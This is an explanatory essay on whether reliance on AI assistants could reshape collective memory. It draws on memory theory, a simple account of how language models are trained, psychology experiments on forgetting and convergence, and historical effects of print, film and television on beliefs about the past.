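# How reliance on AI answers could change what societies remember about the past

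## The argument, and the ideas needed to follow it

Collective memory is the account of the past that members of a group share and treat as part of who they are, whether or not historians agree with it. Families, churches, trades and nations all have one. People have long built it through conversation, ceremony, schooling and print. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, many people have also asked AI assistants about the past. These assistants answer in ordinary language and run on a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text. Some scholars argue that this habit of asking AI could change what later generations believe about history. Others expect it to leave the public better informed.

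### Who invented the radio

Italians usually credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing radio. In the mid-1890s he developed the first apparatus for radio communication over long distances. Russians usually credit Alexander Popov, a teacher at a naval school who presented a radio-based lightning detector to the Russian Physical and Chemical Society in St. Petersburg on 7 May 1895. Russia still marks that date as Radio Day. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that disputes like this one have no hidden correct answer. Several people often make the same discovery independently, and a country's choice of whom to credit reflects the country itself. The Soviet Union campaigned for Popov, partly through the holiday, and Guey and colleagues treat this campaign as a model case of how commemorating someone creates credit for them.

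If a Russian schoolgirl asks her grandmother who invented radio, she will probably hear Popov's name. She can ask where her grandmother learned it, and the answer may be a school lesson sixty years ago. If she opens her textbook instead, she reads the same sentence as every other pupil with that edition, while a pupil in Italy reads a different one. Named authors wrote her textbook, a publisher and perhaps a ministry approved it, and the text doesn't change until the next edition. If she looks on Wikipedia, she finds an article written by volunteers who may never have met, and she can read its earlier versions, the editors' arguments about them, and the sources in the footnotes.

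An AI assistant composes its answer when she asks. She can ask follow-up questions, as she can with her grandmother, but the same system serves millions of other people. She gets the answer in private, so no other reader can correct it. It has no author in the way a textbook does. It may also change with the language of the question. The models that Guey and colleagues tested named Popov in 85 percent of answers to Russian questions and in only about half of the answers in other languages.

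### Memory in conversation and memory in institutions

The theory of collective memory goes back to a 1925 book on the social frameworks of memory by the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945), a student of the philosopher Henri Bergson and the sociologist Émile Durkheim (Erll, 2011, *Memory in Culture*). Halbwachs held that even a person's own memories depend on the people they live among and talk to. Everyone belongs to many groups, from a family or a profession up to a nation, so everyone carries several collective memories at once, as Jan Assmann points out in *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity*. These memories include events that the person never saw. Shur-Ofry (2025), in *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*, gives the example of the first moon landing, which people say they remember even if they were born after it.

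The Egyptologist Jan Assmann divided Halbwachs's idea into two kinds of memory. *Communicative and Cultural Memory* (2008) describes communicative memory as what people pass on in everyday conversation. No institution teaches it and no specialist maintains it, and it reaches back about eighty years, the span of three generations who can still talk to one another. Cultural memory is what texts, monuments, schools, rituals and media preserve after the witnesses have died. It can reach back thousands of years, but only if somebody maintains it, and every society has had people who do this, such as bards, priests, teachers and scholars. Assmann drew on the anthropologist Jan Vansina, who worked with oral societies in Africa. Vansina noticed that people there knew a great deal about recent times and the origin of the world, but very little about anything in between. He called this the floating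 gap because it moves forward with each generation. In literate societies, the memory beyond the gap consists of the dates in schoolbooks and on monuments.

As of 2026, the Second World War ended about eighty years ago, so it is now passing out of communicative memory. Hoskins (2024), in *AI and memory*, describes one attempt to preserve memory of the war. The survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were by then over 85 on average. Japan's public broadcaster NHK had recorded one of them, Yoshiko Kajimoto, answering 900 questions over five days. Visitors to the installation choose from 99 questions, and a life-size image of Kajimoto responds with the matching recording, so every answer is something she really said. A generative system could not guarantee this because it composes new sentences, and Hoskins reports that the institutions in charge of the survivors' testimony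 have hesitated to use one at any scale.

For Jan Assmann, knowledge of the past becomes memory only when people connect it to their identity and see that past as "ours". A Brazilian who learns from a chatbot about the wars of medieval Korea has gained knowledge but not memory in this sense. Such knowledge also matters here. Public knowledge means what a population knows in common and can draw on, together with the institutions that keep it. A poor account of somebody else's history can damage public knowledge without affecting anyone's sense of who they are.

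### Canon and archive

Aleida Assmann's *Canon and Archive* divides cultural memory into two parts, much as a museum displays a small part of what it owns and stores the rest. The canon is what a society keeps in circulation, such as the books that schools teach, the anniversaries, and the few hundred names that everyone has heard. Space in the canon is always limited. The archive is what a society stores without using. Its contents are safe and cataloged, but they mean nothing to the public until a researcher or an artist interprets them.

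She divides forgetting in a similar way. People forget actively when they burn, ban or discard things. They forget passively when they lose or neglect them, and passive forgetting is often reversible because something nobody destroyed may turn up again in an attic. Works also move in both directions between the canon and the archive. Milton and T. S. Eliot have lost much of their former prestige, while scholars bring neglected material back out of the archive. A society whose canon narrows has therefore not lost its past, as long as the archive survives and people still search it.

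AI could push this traffic in either direction. In C2DH's *Artificial intelligence and history* (2026), the historians Frédéric Clavert and Finola Finn suggest that AI could offer more insightful access to historical sources, though they leave open whether it should help write the narrative. Shur-Ofry worries about the opposite effect, because a fluent summary lets readers skip the diaries, letters and photographs behind it. She thinks those sources are sometimes indispensable, especially for events as extreme as the Holocaust, which people in normal circumstances struggle to grasp as real. Material that nobody has digitized cannot be used to train a model.

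### Revision and falsification

Accounts of the past also change for good reasons. A historian finds a new document, or studies an old one with a better question in mind, and the accepted account changes. The historian Marnie Hughes-Warrington, whose book *Artificial Historians* is the subject of *The rise of ‘artificial historians’* (2025), calls historical claims "partially grounded": they are never perfectly true, but they refer to evidence outside themselves and are open to testing by others. If someone found a notebook that showed a working radio in 1890, historians would argue about it and, if the evidence held up, revise the history of radio. This ordinary revision lets a society correct its earlier accounts.

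State-driven revisionism is a government's deliberate falsifying or suppressing of the past. Aleida Assmann bases her description of it on George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which Winston Smith's job is to rewrite old records to match the present needs of the rulers. They have the records rewritten because one authentic scrap of paper could discredit the official version. The best practical test for telling state-driven revisionism from a historian's revision is how people treat the evidence. A historian who revises an account leaves the sources available for later historians to use against it, whereas a falsifying state has to keep them out of reach.

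Many cases fall in between. Popov did give his demonstration in 1895, so a campaign in his favor could repeat that true fact and leave out his rivals. Language models' answers can also lean one way without anyone asking for it. This slant, called latent bias, can remain even when every stated fact is true.

### How a language model produces an answer

Developers start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, and with the training data, a vast collection of text that draws heavily on Wikipedia. The program takes a stretch of this text and computes how probable each possible next word (strictly, word fragment) is. An automatic procedure then compares the prediction with the word that really follows and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. If English texts mostly continue "The inventor of the radio was"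 with Marconi's name, the finished model will give that name a high probability. The adjustments depend on how often names occur and in what contexts, and the procedure never checks who built what in 1895.

The program writes an answer by choosing a next word according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce two different answers. The numbers preserve some passages from the training data nearly word for word, but nobody can reliably trace a sentence in an answer to the page it came from.

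A model at this stage does little more than continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write examples of good answers, or compare several answers and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the numbers again to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. A company can use post-training to make its model mention both Popov and Marconi, add a caution, or decline a subject altogether, whether the aim is fairness or obedience to a censor.

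Many assistants also use retrieval. When a user asks a question, software searches the web or some other collection and gives the model the passages it finds, and the model writes its answer from them. The answer can then cover recent news and include links that readers can check. Retrieval makes the training data matter less and the search matter more, because the ranking of the results determines which few pages, out of thousands, the answer will draw on.

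### The argument in five links

The case that AI could reshape what societies remember depends on five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Many people put their questions about the past to a few systems, which a few companies build.
2. The accounts that those systems give are narrow or slanted, because of the text behind them or because someone wants them so.
3. Readers absorb the accounts. They believe them, retain them and pass them on.
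4. The historical record itself changes, that is, the surviving documents, objects, images and testimony from which people make and check accounts of the past. AI-written text mixes with older material, and later models learn from the mixture.
5. The next generation inherits the result when no witnesses are left to correct it.

The strongest form of the argument is that reliance on AI answers could lead to lock-in, a state in which new evidence no longer dislodges a dominant belief. Researchers have built formal models of this outcome.

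Taha Yasseri's *The Memory Machine* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) comes closest to stating the whole argument. He calls the process the standardization of collective memory. Models favor probable sequences of words, so their answers tend to follow the dominant narratives in the training data and crowd out minority views. Later models then train on those answers, which narrows the range again. People who meet the same claim many times may also conclude that many independent sources support it, even if all the repetitions go back to one. For example, ten articles that ten journalists wrote with the same assistant would look like ten independent sources. Those who remember things differently then feel outnumbered and keep quiet, which makes the agreement look more complete than it is. Yasseri contrasts this with Wikipedia, where editors work in the open.

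His essay argues from mechanisms and does not measure their size. His premise that models cannot access real-time information is also out of date, since it is true of a model by itself but not of an assistant with retrieval. Retrieval gives a curious reader sources to check beyond the answer, but it doesn't remove the worry about dominant narratives.

Andrew Hoskins, now professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, is as worried as Yasseri, but he fears that the past will never settle, whereas Yasseri fears that it will settle too early into one version. Generative AI assembles new material from the messages, photographs and recordings that billions of people have left online over the years. Hoskins calls the result "a past that never existed", because nobody lived through it. Parents of children who died in American shootings, for example, have used AI copies of the children's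 voices in calls to lawmakers about gun control. Hoskins describes a struggle between humans and computers to shape reality. The description of his 2026 book *Memorybot* at the bookseller Backstory repeats this theme and adds that AI makes it impossible for humans to forget.

Hoskins also sees reason for hope. A design studio in Barcelona uses AI to make images of scenes that families have no photographs of. One was for Carmen, aged 94. When she was six, she had stood with her mother on a rented balcony to see her father in the prison opposite. She recognized the scene only when the picture was blurred. These cases are striking, but most of them concern personal memory, and extending them to whole societies is an inference. The psychologist Daniel Schacter told Hoskins in 2021 that there was no evidence that digital media were broadly altering human memory, though he could conceive of it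 happening. Hoskins answers that generative AI has arrived since, which is a fair point but not evidence that generative AI has had this effect.

Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, sees AI as the past itself, in synthesized form, acting on the present. He entirely rejects the idea of a contest with machines.

### The opposite expectation

In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams predicts a gain. He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the crowd, and that language models move it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, approvingly quotes a description of the models as "a technocratising force". Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) points to an article that finds some support for Williams's view in the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. That evidence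 concerns politics and may not apply to history. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, draws a comparison with the decades when three television networks supplied most American news. With so few channels, the networks took similar approaches and fostered consensus. They also relied heavily on official sources, which is a reason for caution about the comparison.

Williams and Yasseri disagree less than it seems. Both expect large numbers of people to receive similar answers, but they differ over whether those answers will resemble the best-supported account or the most repeated one. For many questions about the past, the two accounts are the same. People don't need several views on the year a war began, and if assistants talk people out of a false belief about a massacre, public knowledge improves. The two accounts can differ on whom to credit, what to commemorate or whose suffering to emphasise.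 Experts have no agreed answer to these questions, so assistants may give the most repeated one. Hughes-Warrington thinks that AI platforms do give similar, conventional responses on world history, but she denies that AI threatens history, as long as historians accept the invitation to help build it.

Each of the five claims can also be wrong even if the others are right. People may go on learning most of their history from school, family and film, or they may use several assistants, which Shur-Ofry expects would expose different users to different narratives. An assistant may give a broader account than a textbook, for example by naming two inventors where the textbook names one. Readers may forget what they read within a week. The archive may stay intact while the canon shrinks. And a generation without witnesses can still correct mistakes about the past, as historians of ancient Rome have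 done for centuries.

A chain of claims like this is weaker than it seems. If each of the five claims had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. But the claims are not really independent. A government that controls both a country's main assistant and its archives would make several of them true at once. Some of the harm also occurs even if the later claims prove false. A generation that absorbs a slanted account has been misled even if its grandchildren correct it, and AI-written pages can clutter the historical record whether or not anyone believes them.

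## How groups forget and come to agree without any AI

People were forgetting most of their history long before chatbots existed. If a survey in 2035 finds that few American students can name Gerald Ford, researchers would need to estimate how many would have forgotten him anyway before blaming AI. Psychologists can make that estimate for presidents because they have given students the same memory test since the 1970s.

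### The presidents test

*Forgetting the presidents* (Roediger and DeSoto, 2014) compared the answers of 415 undergraduates who took a recall test on the US presidents in 1974, 1991 or 2009. The students filled in a sheet of numbered blanks with every president they could remember, in order of service, and wrote a name to one side if they didn't know where it belonged.

The curve had the same shape each time. Almost everyone knew George Washington and the president then in office. Going back from the sitting president, recall fell in a roughly straight line over eight or nine predecessors. It then stayed low through the middle of the list, apart from a spike at Abraham Lincoln and the two men who followed him. Every new president pushes the earlier ones further down that line. In 1974 nearly all the students could place Lyndon Johnson as the 36th president. In 1991 53 percent could, and in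 2009 only 20 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Most American presidents destined to fade from nation’s memory, study suggests*. Every student remembered Richard Nixon in 1974, but by 2009 only a quarter did, as Stephan Lewandowsky notes in the Psychonomic Society's *Teddy Who?*

The difference between people who lived through the Johnson years and their children explains only a small part of why fewer people now recall him. In 2014 Roediger and DeSoto also tested 497 adults aged 18 to 69, in three age groups that would have been at college around the dates of the three student tests. The older groups' memories reached slightly further back, but otherwise the three curves looked much alike. The baby boomers had presumably known Johnson's place in the list when they were 20, and many had since forgotten it.

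Forgetting also levels off. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Faded Memories*, recall of the presidents up to Calvin Coolidge, who left office in 1929, had already stopped declining. Nobody has a good explanation for which presidents people still remember. Lincoln is remembered for the Civil War and the end of slavery. John F. Kennedy is remembered much better than Johnson, and people tend to credit his assassination, but Roediger points out that James Garfield and William McKinley were also assassinated, and few people remember them.

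Roediger and DeSoto used these curves to predict that by about 2040 Americans will remember Harry Truman as poorly as McKinley. Roediger expects Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to reach the level of Millard Fillmore by 2060. The two researchers published these forecasts eight years before ChatGPT appeared, which makes them rare in this subject as predictions of what would happen without AI assistants. If recall of Truman departs sharply from the predicted curve in the 2030s, something new will have affected it, though not necessarily AI.

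People may still recognize a name they can't recall. In a later study, *Recognizing the Presidents*, Roediger and DeSoto (2016) showed 326 people the presidents' full names mixed in with false ones. The participants recognized 88 percent of the presidents, whereas Americans can recall only about half without help. This difference matters for anyone who learns history by asking questions, because a person who would recognize Chester Arthur's name but never thinks of it will not ask an assistant about him.

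### A formula for fading attention

The presidents test covers one short list in one country. Candia-Castro-Vallejos, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *The Universal Decay of Human Collective Memory*, looked for a general law, and built it from the distinction between communicative memory, which lives in talk, and cultural memory, which lives in records. Their model follows the attention that a song, a scientific paper or an athlete receives over time:

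du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

Here t is the time in years since the thing appeared, u is the attention that comes from conversation, and v is the attention that comes from records. In the first equation, attention from conversation shrinks at the rate p + r. It dies away at the rate p and passes into records at the rate r, because somebody is more likely to write something down the more people talk about it. In the second equation, attention from records grows by what arrives from conversation and fades at the rate q. Thomas (2019) explains in *How do we remember?* that this fading is relative. A book may stay on the shelf forever, but its share of the total shrinks as new books arrive.

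The first equation describes anything that loses a constant proportion of itself, like a radioactive material. If N is the attention at the start and e is the constant 2.718..., its solution is

u(t) = N e^(−(p+r)t)

To get v, put this expression into the second equation, multiply both sides by e^(qt) and integrate from the starting point, when no records exist yet:

v(t) = Nr/(p + r − q) × (e^(−qt) − e^(−(p+r)t))

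Total attention, S(t), is the sum of the two:

S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × ((p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r e^(−qt))

The first exponential dies out quickly. The second declines so slowly that it looks almost flat. One of the illustrative settings that Candia-Castro-Vallejos and colleagues plot is p = 0.25, r = 0.10 and q = 0.005. With N = 100, the formula becomes S(t) = 71.0e^(−0.35t) + 29.0e^(−0.005t), which gives these values:

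| Years | From conversation | From records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 8.4 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 17.4 | 23.2 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 26.7 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 22.6 |

Attention falls by 70 percent in the first decade and by less than a quarter over the next forty years. The level where it settles depends heavily on r, the share that passes into records each year. If r were 3 percent instead of 10, the total after twenty years would be about 10 instead of 26.

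The researchers fitted the curve to citations of physics papers and American patents, plays of songs and film trailers, and Wikipedia page views of athletes. It matched the data better than the simpler curves that earlier studies had used. They also estimated that records take over from conversation after 5 to 10 years for songs, films and papers, and after 15 to 30 for athletes. These durations are closer to the time it takes for conversation to die out, which is how Thomas reads them. The formula for the changeover calculates when the two exponentials contribute equally to the yearly decline, and by then hardly any conversation is left. In the example above, it gives 15 years, although records overtake conversation after little more than four.

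They are also much shorter than the eighty years that Jan Assmann gives for communicative memory. Assmann was thinking of grandparents talking about a war, which is different from what page views of retired tennis players measure. The researchers did not test historical events. For songs, films and athletes, they had data from only one point in time, so they compared old items with new ones instead of following the same items as they aged.

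The dates also depend on the time scale studied. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) split 2,362 series of daily mentions, covering the 400 days after a public figure's death, into a fast-fading part and a constant baseline. The fading part dropped below the baseline after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter. A constant baseline is compatible with the slow exponential above, which loses only half a percent in a year.

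The model is most useful to the argument about AI as a list of places where an effect could show up. If assistants make old records easier to find, q should fall and the past should fade more slowly. If people ask a machine in private instead of talking to each other, p might rise. The model's equations let conversation feed the records but not the reverse, so it would need another term to account for assistants that turn old documents into chat.

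### What listeners forget

When people remember an event, some of its details survive because somebody repeats them. Psychologists have found that this repetition can also weaken people's memory of other details, rather than just leaving them to fade. Neither the test nor the formula covers the details of remembered events.

Stone, Luminet and colleagues, in *Do public speeches induce “collective” forgetting?*, describe the standard laboratory task. Participants learn pairs of words, such as animal–cat, animal–dog, vegetable–pea and vegetable–broccoli. They practice only some of the pairs, for example by completing "animal–c___", and then try to recall them all. They remember "cat" best, but they remember "dog" worse than "pea" or "broccoli", although they practiced none of those three. Ordinary fading can't explain this, since it should have affected all three equally. A common explanation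 is that "dog" competes when a person searches for "cat", so the mind suppresses it, and the suppression lingers. Psychologists call the effect retrieval-induced forgetting.

In *Silence Is Not Golden* (2007), Cuc, Koppel and Hirst tested whether someone who only listens forgets in the same way as the person recalling. Two people studied the same material, and then one of them recalled part of it aloud. The first experiment used word pairs, the second used stories, and in the third the two people simply talked. In all three, listeners also forgot skipped material related to what they had heard. They probably recall silently along with the speaker and so suppress the same related memories.

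Suppose a class has learned about both Marconi and Popov, and a speaker then retells the story of radio, saying nothing false but mentioning only Marconi. By this mechanism, the pupils should later find Popov harder to recall than, say, the inventor of the sewing machine, whom the speaker didn't mention either.

The effect extends to memories that matter to people. *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation* found it in recollections of the September 11 attacks, which people had gone over many times. But Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, found it only for words that come readily to mind as members of their category, presumably because weaker items offer little competition. Abel and Baeuml (2015), in *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, start from evidence that selective recall sometimes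 helps people remember the rest, and examine how this depends on people's access to the context in which they first learned the material.

### Ten people, three chats each

A conversation changes the memories of both people in it. In *Mnemonic convergence in social networks*, Coman, Momennejad and colleagues (2016) studied how many such conversations affect a group, using fourteen communities of ten people each. According to Princeton University's *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories* (2016), participants read four facts about each of four invented Peace Corps volunteers and wrote down what they remembered. Each participant then had three text chats of two and a half minutes with different members of the group, and afterward wrote down alone what they still remembered. The procedure took 30 to 40 minutes.

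To measure agreement, the researchers turned each person's answers into a row of sixteen ones and zeros, with a one for each fact recalled. They calculated the similarity between each pair of rows and averaged it over all 45 pairs. Momennejad (2022) explains in *Collective minds* that the score counts shared forgetting as well as shared remembering. Ten people who all remember the same twelve facts and forget the other four would therefore agree perfectly.

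After the chats, the groups agreed more. Pairs who had talked directly grew most alike, but people who had never talked to each other also converged, more so when fewer intermediaries connected them. In some groups, the researchers arranged the chats in clusters, so that people mostly talked within a small circle. These groups converged less than groups without clusters, where fewer people separated the most distant members.

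The order of conversations may also affect how much a group's memories converge. *Bridge ties bind collective memories* compared groups in which conversations between clusters came first with groups in which conversations within clusters came first. The convergence score rose by 0.22 in the former and by 0.18 in the latter. With a p-value of 0.052 and only a dozen groups, that difference could be due to chance.

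### One speaker for everybody

These experiments explain why a single source that addresses everyone might matter more than its accuracy suggests. In ordinary life, speakers leave out different things. Suppose each speaker mentions a random 60 percent of the facts about an event. Someone who hears five speakers will miss any given fact about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). Someone who consults one source five times and gets the same selection each time will miss it 40 percent of the time. Each repetition also gives that person practice recalling the facts the source includes, which should make related facts that it omits harder to recall.

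The damage to a group could be larger than the damage to any one member, because people can fill each other's gaps only if they have forgotten different things. A shared assistant also puts any two of its users only two steps apart, much closer than most people are. But unlike the people in Princeton's chats, an assistant doesn't normally carry one user's memories to the next. It chooses for itself what to tell each user, more like a public speaker.

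Experiments with public speakers give mixed results. Coman, Kolling and colleagues (2012) found in *Mnemonic convergence* that a public figure's influence on a person's memories spreads through later conversations, but only between people with similar attitudes. Momennejad describes an experiment by Vlasceanu and Coman in which a speaker endorsed some of a set of statements to groups of twelve. The endorsements made certain beliefs come to mind more easily, and the group's conversations then amplified the change. By contrast, Enz and Coman (2020) found in *Propagation of Health Information in Networked Communities* that what the first people in a chain of chats recalled had minimal influence on what the group later remembered. The groups' memories also became more complete after the conversations.

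The closest thing to a test on a real public comes from Belgium, where King Albert II gave a televised address to the nation on 21 July 2012. A week before and a week after the speech, Stone and colleagues asked Belgians to list six facts about each of four subjects. The King discussed two of these, the economy and the conflict between the country's language groups, but not Brussels or Belgian history. Before the speech, French and Dutch speakers listed about the same number of facts on the subjects he would raise, averaging 5.5 and 5.2. Afterwards, French speakers who had followed the speech listed only 3.0, compared with 4.5 for Dutch speakers. Stone and colleagues suggest that many Dutch speakers see the King as belonging to the other side, and so did not recall these subjects along with him.

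This explanation fits laboratory evidence that the effect is stronger when speaker and listener belong to the same group. But only 35 people in the study had followed the speech, and they had chosen to do so. The difference in how the speech affected the two language groups also fell well short of statistical significance (p = 0.17).

Nobody seems to have tested any of this with an AI assistant as the speaker. Experiments with AI summaries have so far tested other effects, mainly on what readers learn and believe. *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (2025) adapts a human memory experiment to test whether chatbots forget, but it doesn't test their users. In a cheap, direct test, people could study a set of facts, read an assistant's summary that covers half the facts on one subject and none on another, and then try to recall all of them.

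The effect of relying on AI is hard to predict. Participants' memories in the Princeton University study converged through text chats with partners they couldn't see, so a voice or a face isn't necessary. But people recall along with a speaker partly because they feel some bond with that speaker, and they may feel none with a machine. The experiments also lasted less than an hour, or a couple of weeks in Belgium, so they may not show what would happen over a generation. The mechanism can do good too. Alin Coman, who led the Princeton study, recommends that officials counter a misconception by repeating accurate facts closely related to it, because people who talk about those facts will tend to forget the error.

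All of this applies only to people who already knew the fact the speaker left out. A pupil who first learns about the invention of radio from an AI assistant that mentions only Marconi has no memory of Popov to suppress. The pupil simply doesn't learn about him, as if a textbook had left him out.

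## What print, film, television and Wikipedia did to beliefs about the past

A textbook that leaves out Popov can shape what the public knows about the past, and films, television and Wikipedia have done so too. These media differ in who chooses the content and how easily anyone can check it. Researchers have measured the effects of some of them, which gives a rough idea of what to expect from AI assistants.

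### Print and the fixed text

Scribes who copied books by hand repeated earlier scribes' mistakes and added their own. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that the press reversed this accumulation of errors. A printer could make hundreds of nearly identical copies, so readers in different cities could spot the same error and write to the printer, who could correct it in the next edition. She called this property typographical fixity. Printing also helped preserve records. Eisenstein quotes Thomas Jefferson, who collected Virginia's early laws when some survived only in manuscript and thought that printing many copies would protect them better than locking the originals away.

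Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early readers couldn't count on printed copies being accurate or identical. Printers pirated, abridged and altered books without asking the author. They also corrected pages during a print run and bound the old sheets together with the new, which is why surviving copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 differ from one another. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the star observations of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, against his wishes and in a form he considered corrupt. Flamsteed later got hold of most of the copies and burned them.

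Johns argues that people had to build the trust that readers now place in print. London's printers and booksellers belonged to a guild, the Stationers' Company, which kept a register of who had the right to print each title and could punish members who ignored it. Buyers learned which shops and names to rely on. Johns and Eisenstein agree that readers could eventually depend on a good edition, but they disagree about how much the printing press itself contributed to that reliability. Neither could measure what people came to believe, because nobody surveyed readers at the time.

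An AI assistant lacks even the fixity that Eisenstein attributed to print, because its answers vary and its users have no shared page to correct. If Johns is right, people could still build checks around AI as they did around print, though that took generations.

### A film that reconciled white Americans

After the American Civil War of 1861–1865, former Confederates developed a version of its history that historians call the Lost Cause. They claimed that the South had fought for freedom rather than slavery, that it had lost only because the North's forces were much larger, and that letting Black people vote threatened white people everywhere. In 1915 the director D. W. Griffith put an extreme form of this story on screen in *The Birth of a Nation*. Audiences had little to check it against, since radio had not yet arrived and most news came from a few local papers. Civil rights groups tried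 to have the film banned, with mixed results. By one industry estimate, 50 million people had seen it by 1930.

Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation Narratives*, followed 965 counties month by month from 1910 to 1920. They used advertisements and reports in local newspapers to work out when the film reached each county. Simply comparing counties that showed the film with counties that didn't could mislead, because those that showed it were more urban and more literate, and opinion there might have changed anyway.

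The researchers solved this problem with another film, *The Million Dollar Mystery*, which came out 231 days before Griffith's. It was about a secret society's hunt for a lost fortune and had nothing to do with the war. Both films needed theaters, and distributors had to ship a limited number of reels around the country, so the films traveled similar routes. By the end of 1920, 79 percent of the counties that had shown the *Mystery* had also shown *The Birth of a Nation*, compared with 23 percent of other counties. The researchers could therefore use the earlier film's route to predict where and when Griffith's would arrive, regardless of local opinion.

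Their main measure was the language of local newspapers. They built an index of how often the papers used twenty patriotic terms, such as "Stars and Stripes", relative to twenty divisive ones, such as "secession", and left out every page that mentioned the film by name. After the date on which the earlier film's route predicted a showing, the index rose by 0.410. The prediction was imperfect, and it raised the probability of a real showing by only 0.375. If Griffith's film caused the whole rise, its effect was

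0.410 / 0.375 = 1.09

This is slightly more than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely an index varies. The simple comparison gave an effect of only 0.40. Esposito and colleagues suggest that errors in the record of showings made that figure too low. They also suggest that their preferred method gives more weight to urban counties, where the film probably had more influence. A cautious reader may prefer the smaller figure, which is still substantial for a single film.

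Behavior also changed. The chance that a county had at least one navy recruit in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 3 percent, though the data cover only recruits who later died in service. White parents became 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose a baby name that was more popular on the other side of the old North-South divide. Newspapers also referred to "White Americans" more often and carried more job advertisements for whites only, in the North as much as in the South. A companion study by Desmond Ang found that the film increased lynchings, race riots and support for the Ku Klux Klan.

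Two checks support the conclusion that Griffith's film caused these changes. *The Million Dollar Mystery* had no effect in counties that never showed *The Birth of a Nation*, or anywhere before Griffith's film came out. The change in newspaper language also grew over the following months, which is consistent with people continuing to argue about the story in churches, clubs and families. But none of these measures shows what anyone believed about the causes of the war.

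### Errors that students had read the correction to

Laboratory experiments test beliefs about particular facts more directly. Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009), in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, gave students short, accurate texts on historical topics and showed them film clips on some of the same topics. The clips lasted about five minutes, as Jarrett (2009) explains in *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*, and each contained one detail that matched the text and one that contradicted it. For instance, a clip from *The Last Samurai* shows American soldiers coming to Japan to prepare the Imperial Army to fight rebels, but the Japanese had hired French advisers.

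A week later, the students answered questions about the texts. When the film agreed with the text, they recalled about 50 percent more than after reading alone, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*. When the film contradicted the text, they gave the film's version as much as half of the time. Many were confident in these wrong answers, and some misremembered reading the film's error in the text.

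A general warning that popular films can be inaccurate did not help the students who received it. A specific warning that identified the error before the clip began removed most or all of the effect. But Butler told Live Science, in *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*, that over time people might forget the warning and remember only the wrong information. Asking students to find the errors themselves doesn't seem to work. In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (Umanath, Butler and Marsh, 2012), students who were told to watch for inaccuracies still learned the false details.

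AI companies often display a notice that their assistant can make mistakes. This notice resembles the general warning, so it probably does little to protect memory. To write a specific warning, someone must already know which detail is wrong. A teacher can prepare one for a film because every class sees the same film, but nobody can prepare one for an answer that an assistant writes on the spot for one person.

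The experiments were small, with 108 students in all, and they tested details that few people care about. They also show the benefit of a vivid, accurate source. If AI assistants are usually accurate about history, the same mechanism could help people remember it better.

### *Holocaust* on West German television

In April 1978 the American network NBC broadcast *Holocaust*, a four-part drama about two fictional German families, the Weisses and the Dorfs. Almost all of the Weisses, who are Jewish, are murdered. Erik Dorf becomes an aide to the SS leader Reinhard Heydrich and helps organize the killing. The writer Elie Wiesel, who had survived the camps, said the series trivialized the Holocaust and feared that uninformed viewers would be unable to tell fact from fiction.

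A handful of television executives decided whether and how West Germans would see the series *Holocaust*. In *Die Fernsehserie "Holocaust" als Medienereignis*, Wilke (2005) recounts that the directors of the public broadcasters voted only five to four to show it on their main channel. They then compromised by showing it on their regional channels, which they linked for the occasion. The Cologne broadcaster WDR, which had acquired the series, also edited it. In *Film und Fernsehen als Medien der gesellschaftlichen Vergegenwärtigung des Holocaust*, Schulz (2007) used WDR's archive to reconstruct the changes. The editors shortened an execution scene because the firing squad wore Polish army coats, which was historically false. They also cut about the last seven minutes, in which the surviving son leaves for Palestine and plays football with children. The German version ends with Dorf's uncle,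 who admits that he saw the crimes and did nothing, and says that everyone shares the guilt.

Viewers had unusual help in judging the series. The broadcasters showed a documentary on the persecution of the Jews a week beforehand and held a studio discussion with experts after each episode. About 30,000 people called during the week, and government education agencies received 450,000 requests for background material. More than 20 million people, roughly half of the country's adults, saw at least part of the series. There were only three channels at the time, and Wilke doubts that anything similar could happen now that there are so many.

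A government education agency and WDR planned surveys before the Holocaust series aired. Researchers interviewed 800 people before the broadcast, 1,800 immediately afterward and 500 again 14 weeks later, according to JTA's *Study Shows Holocaust Series Produced Slight but Significant Change in Attitude*. Nearly two thirds of viewers reported that the series had shaken them deeply. Right after the broadcast, 60 percent thought it had made Nazism easier to understand, and 14 weeks later 54 percent still did. The share who considered it a good history lesson fell from 70 to 65 percent. These results are fairly stable, but they reflect people's own judgments of the series and of what they learned, and don't measure what they knew.

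Polls on a harder question gave a different picture. JTA's *Impact of Holocaust Series Not Lasting* compares three of them on whether West Germany should go on prosecuting Nazi crimes:

| Poll | Continue | End |
|---|---|---|
| November 1978 | 31% | 53% |
| February 1979 (viewers only) | 51% | 45% |
| One year later | 34% | 57% |
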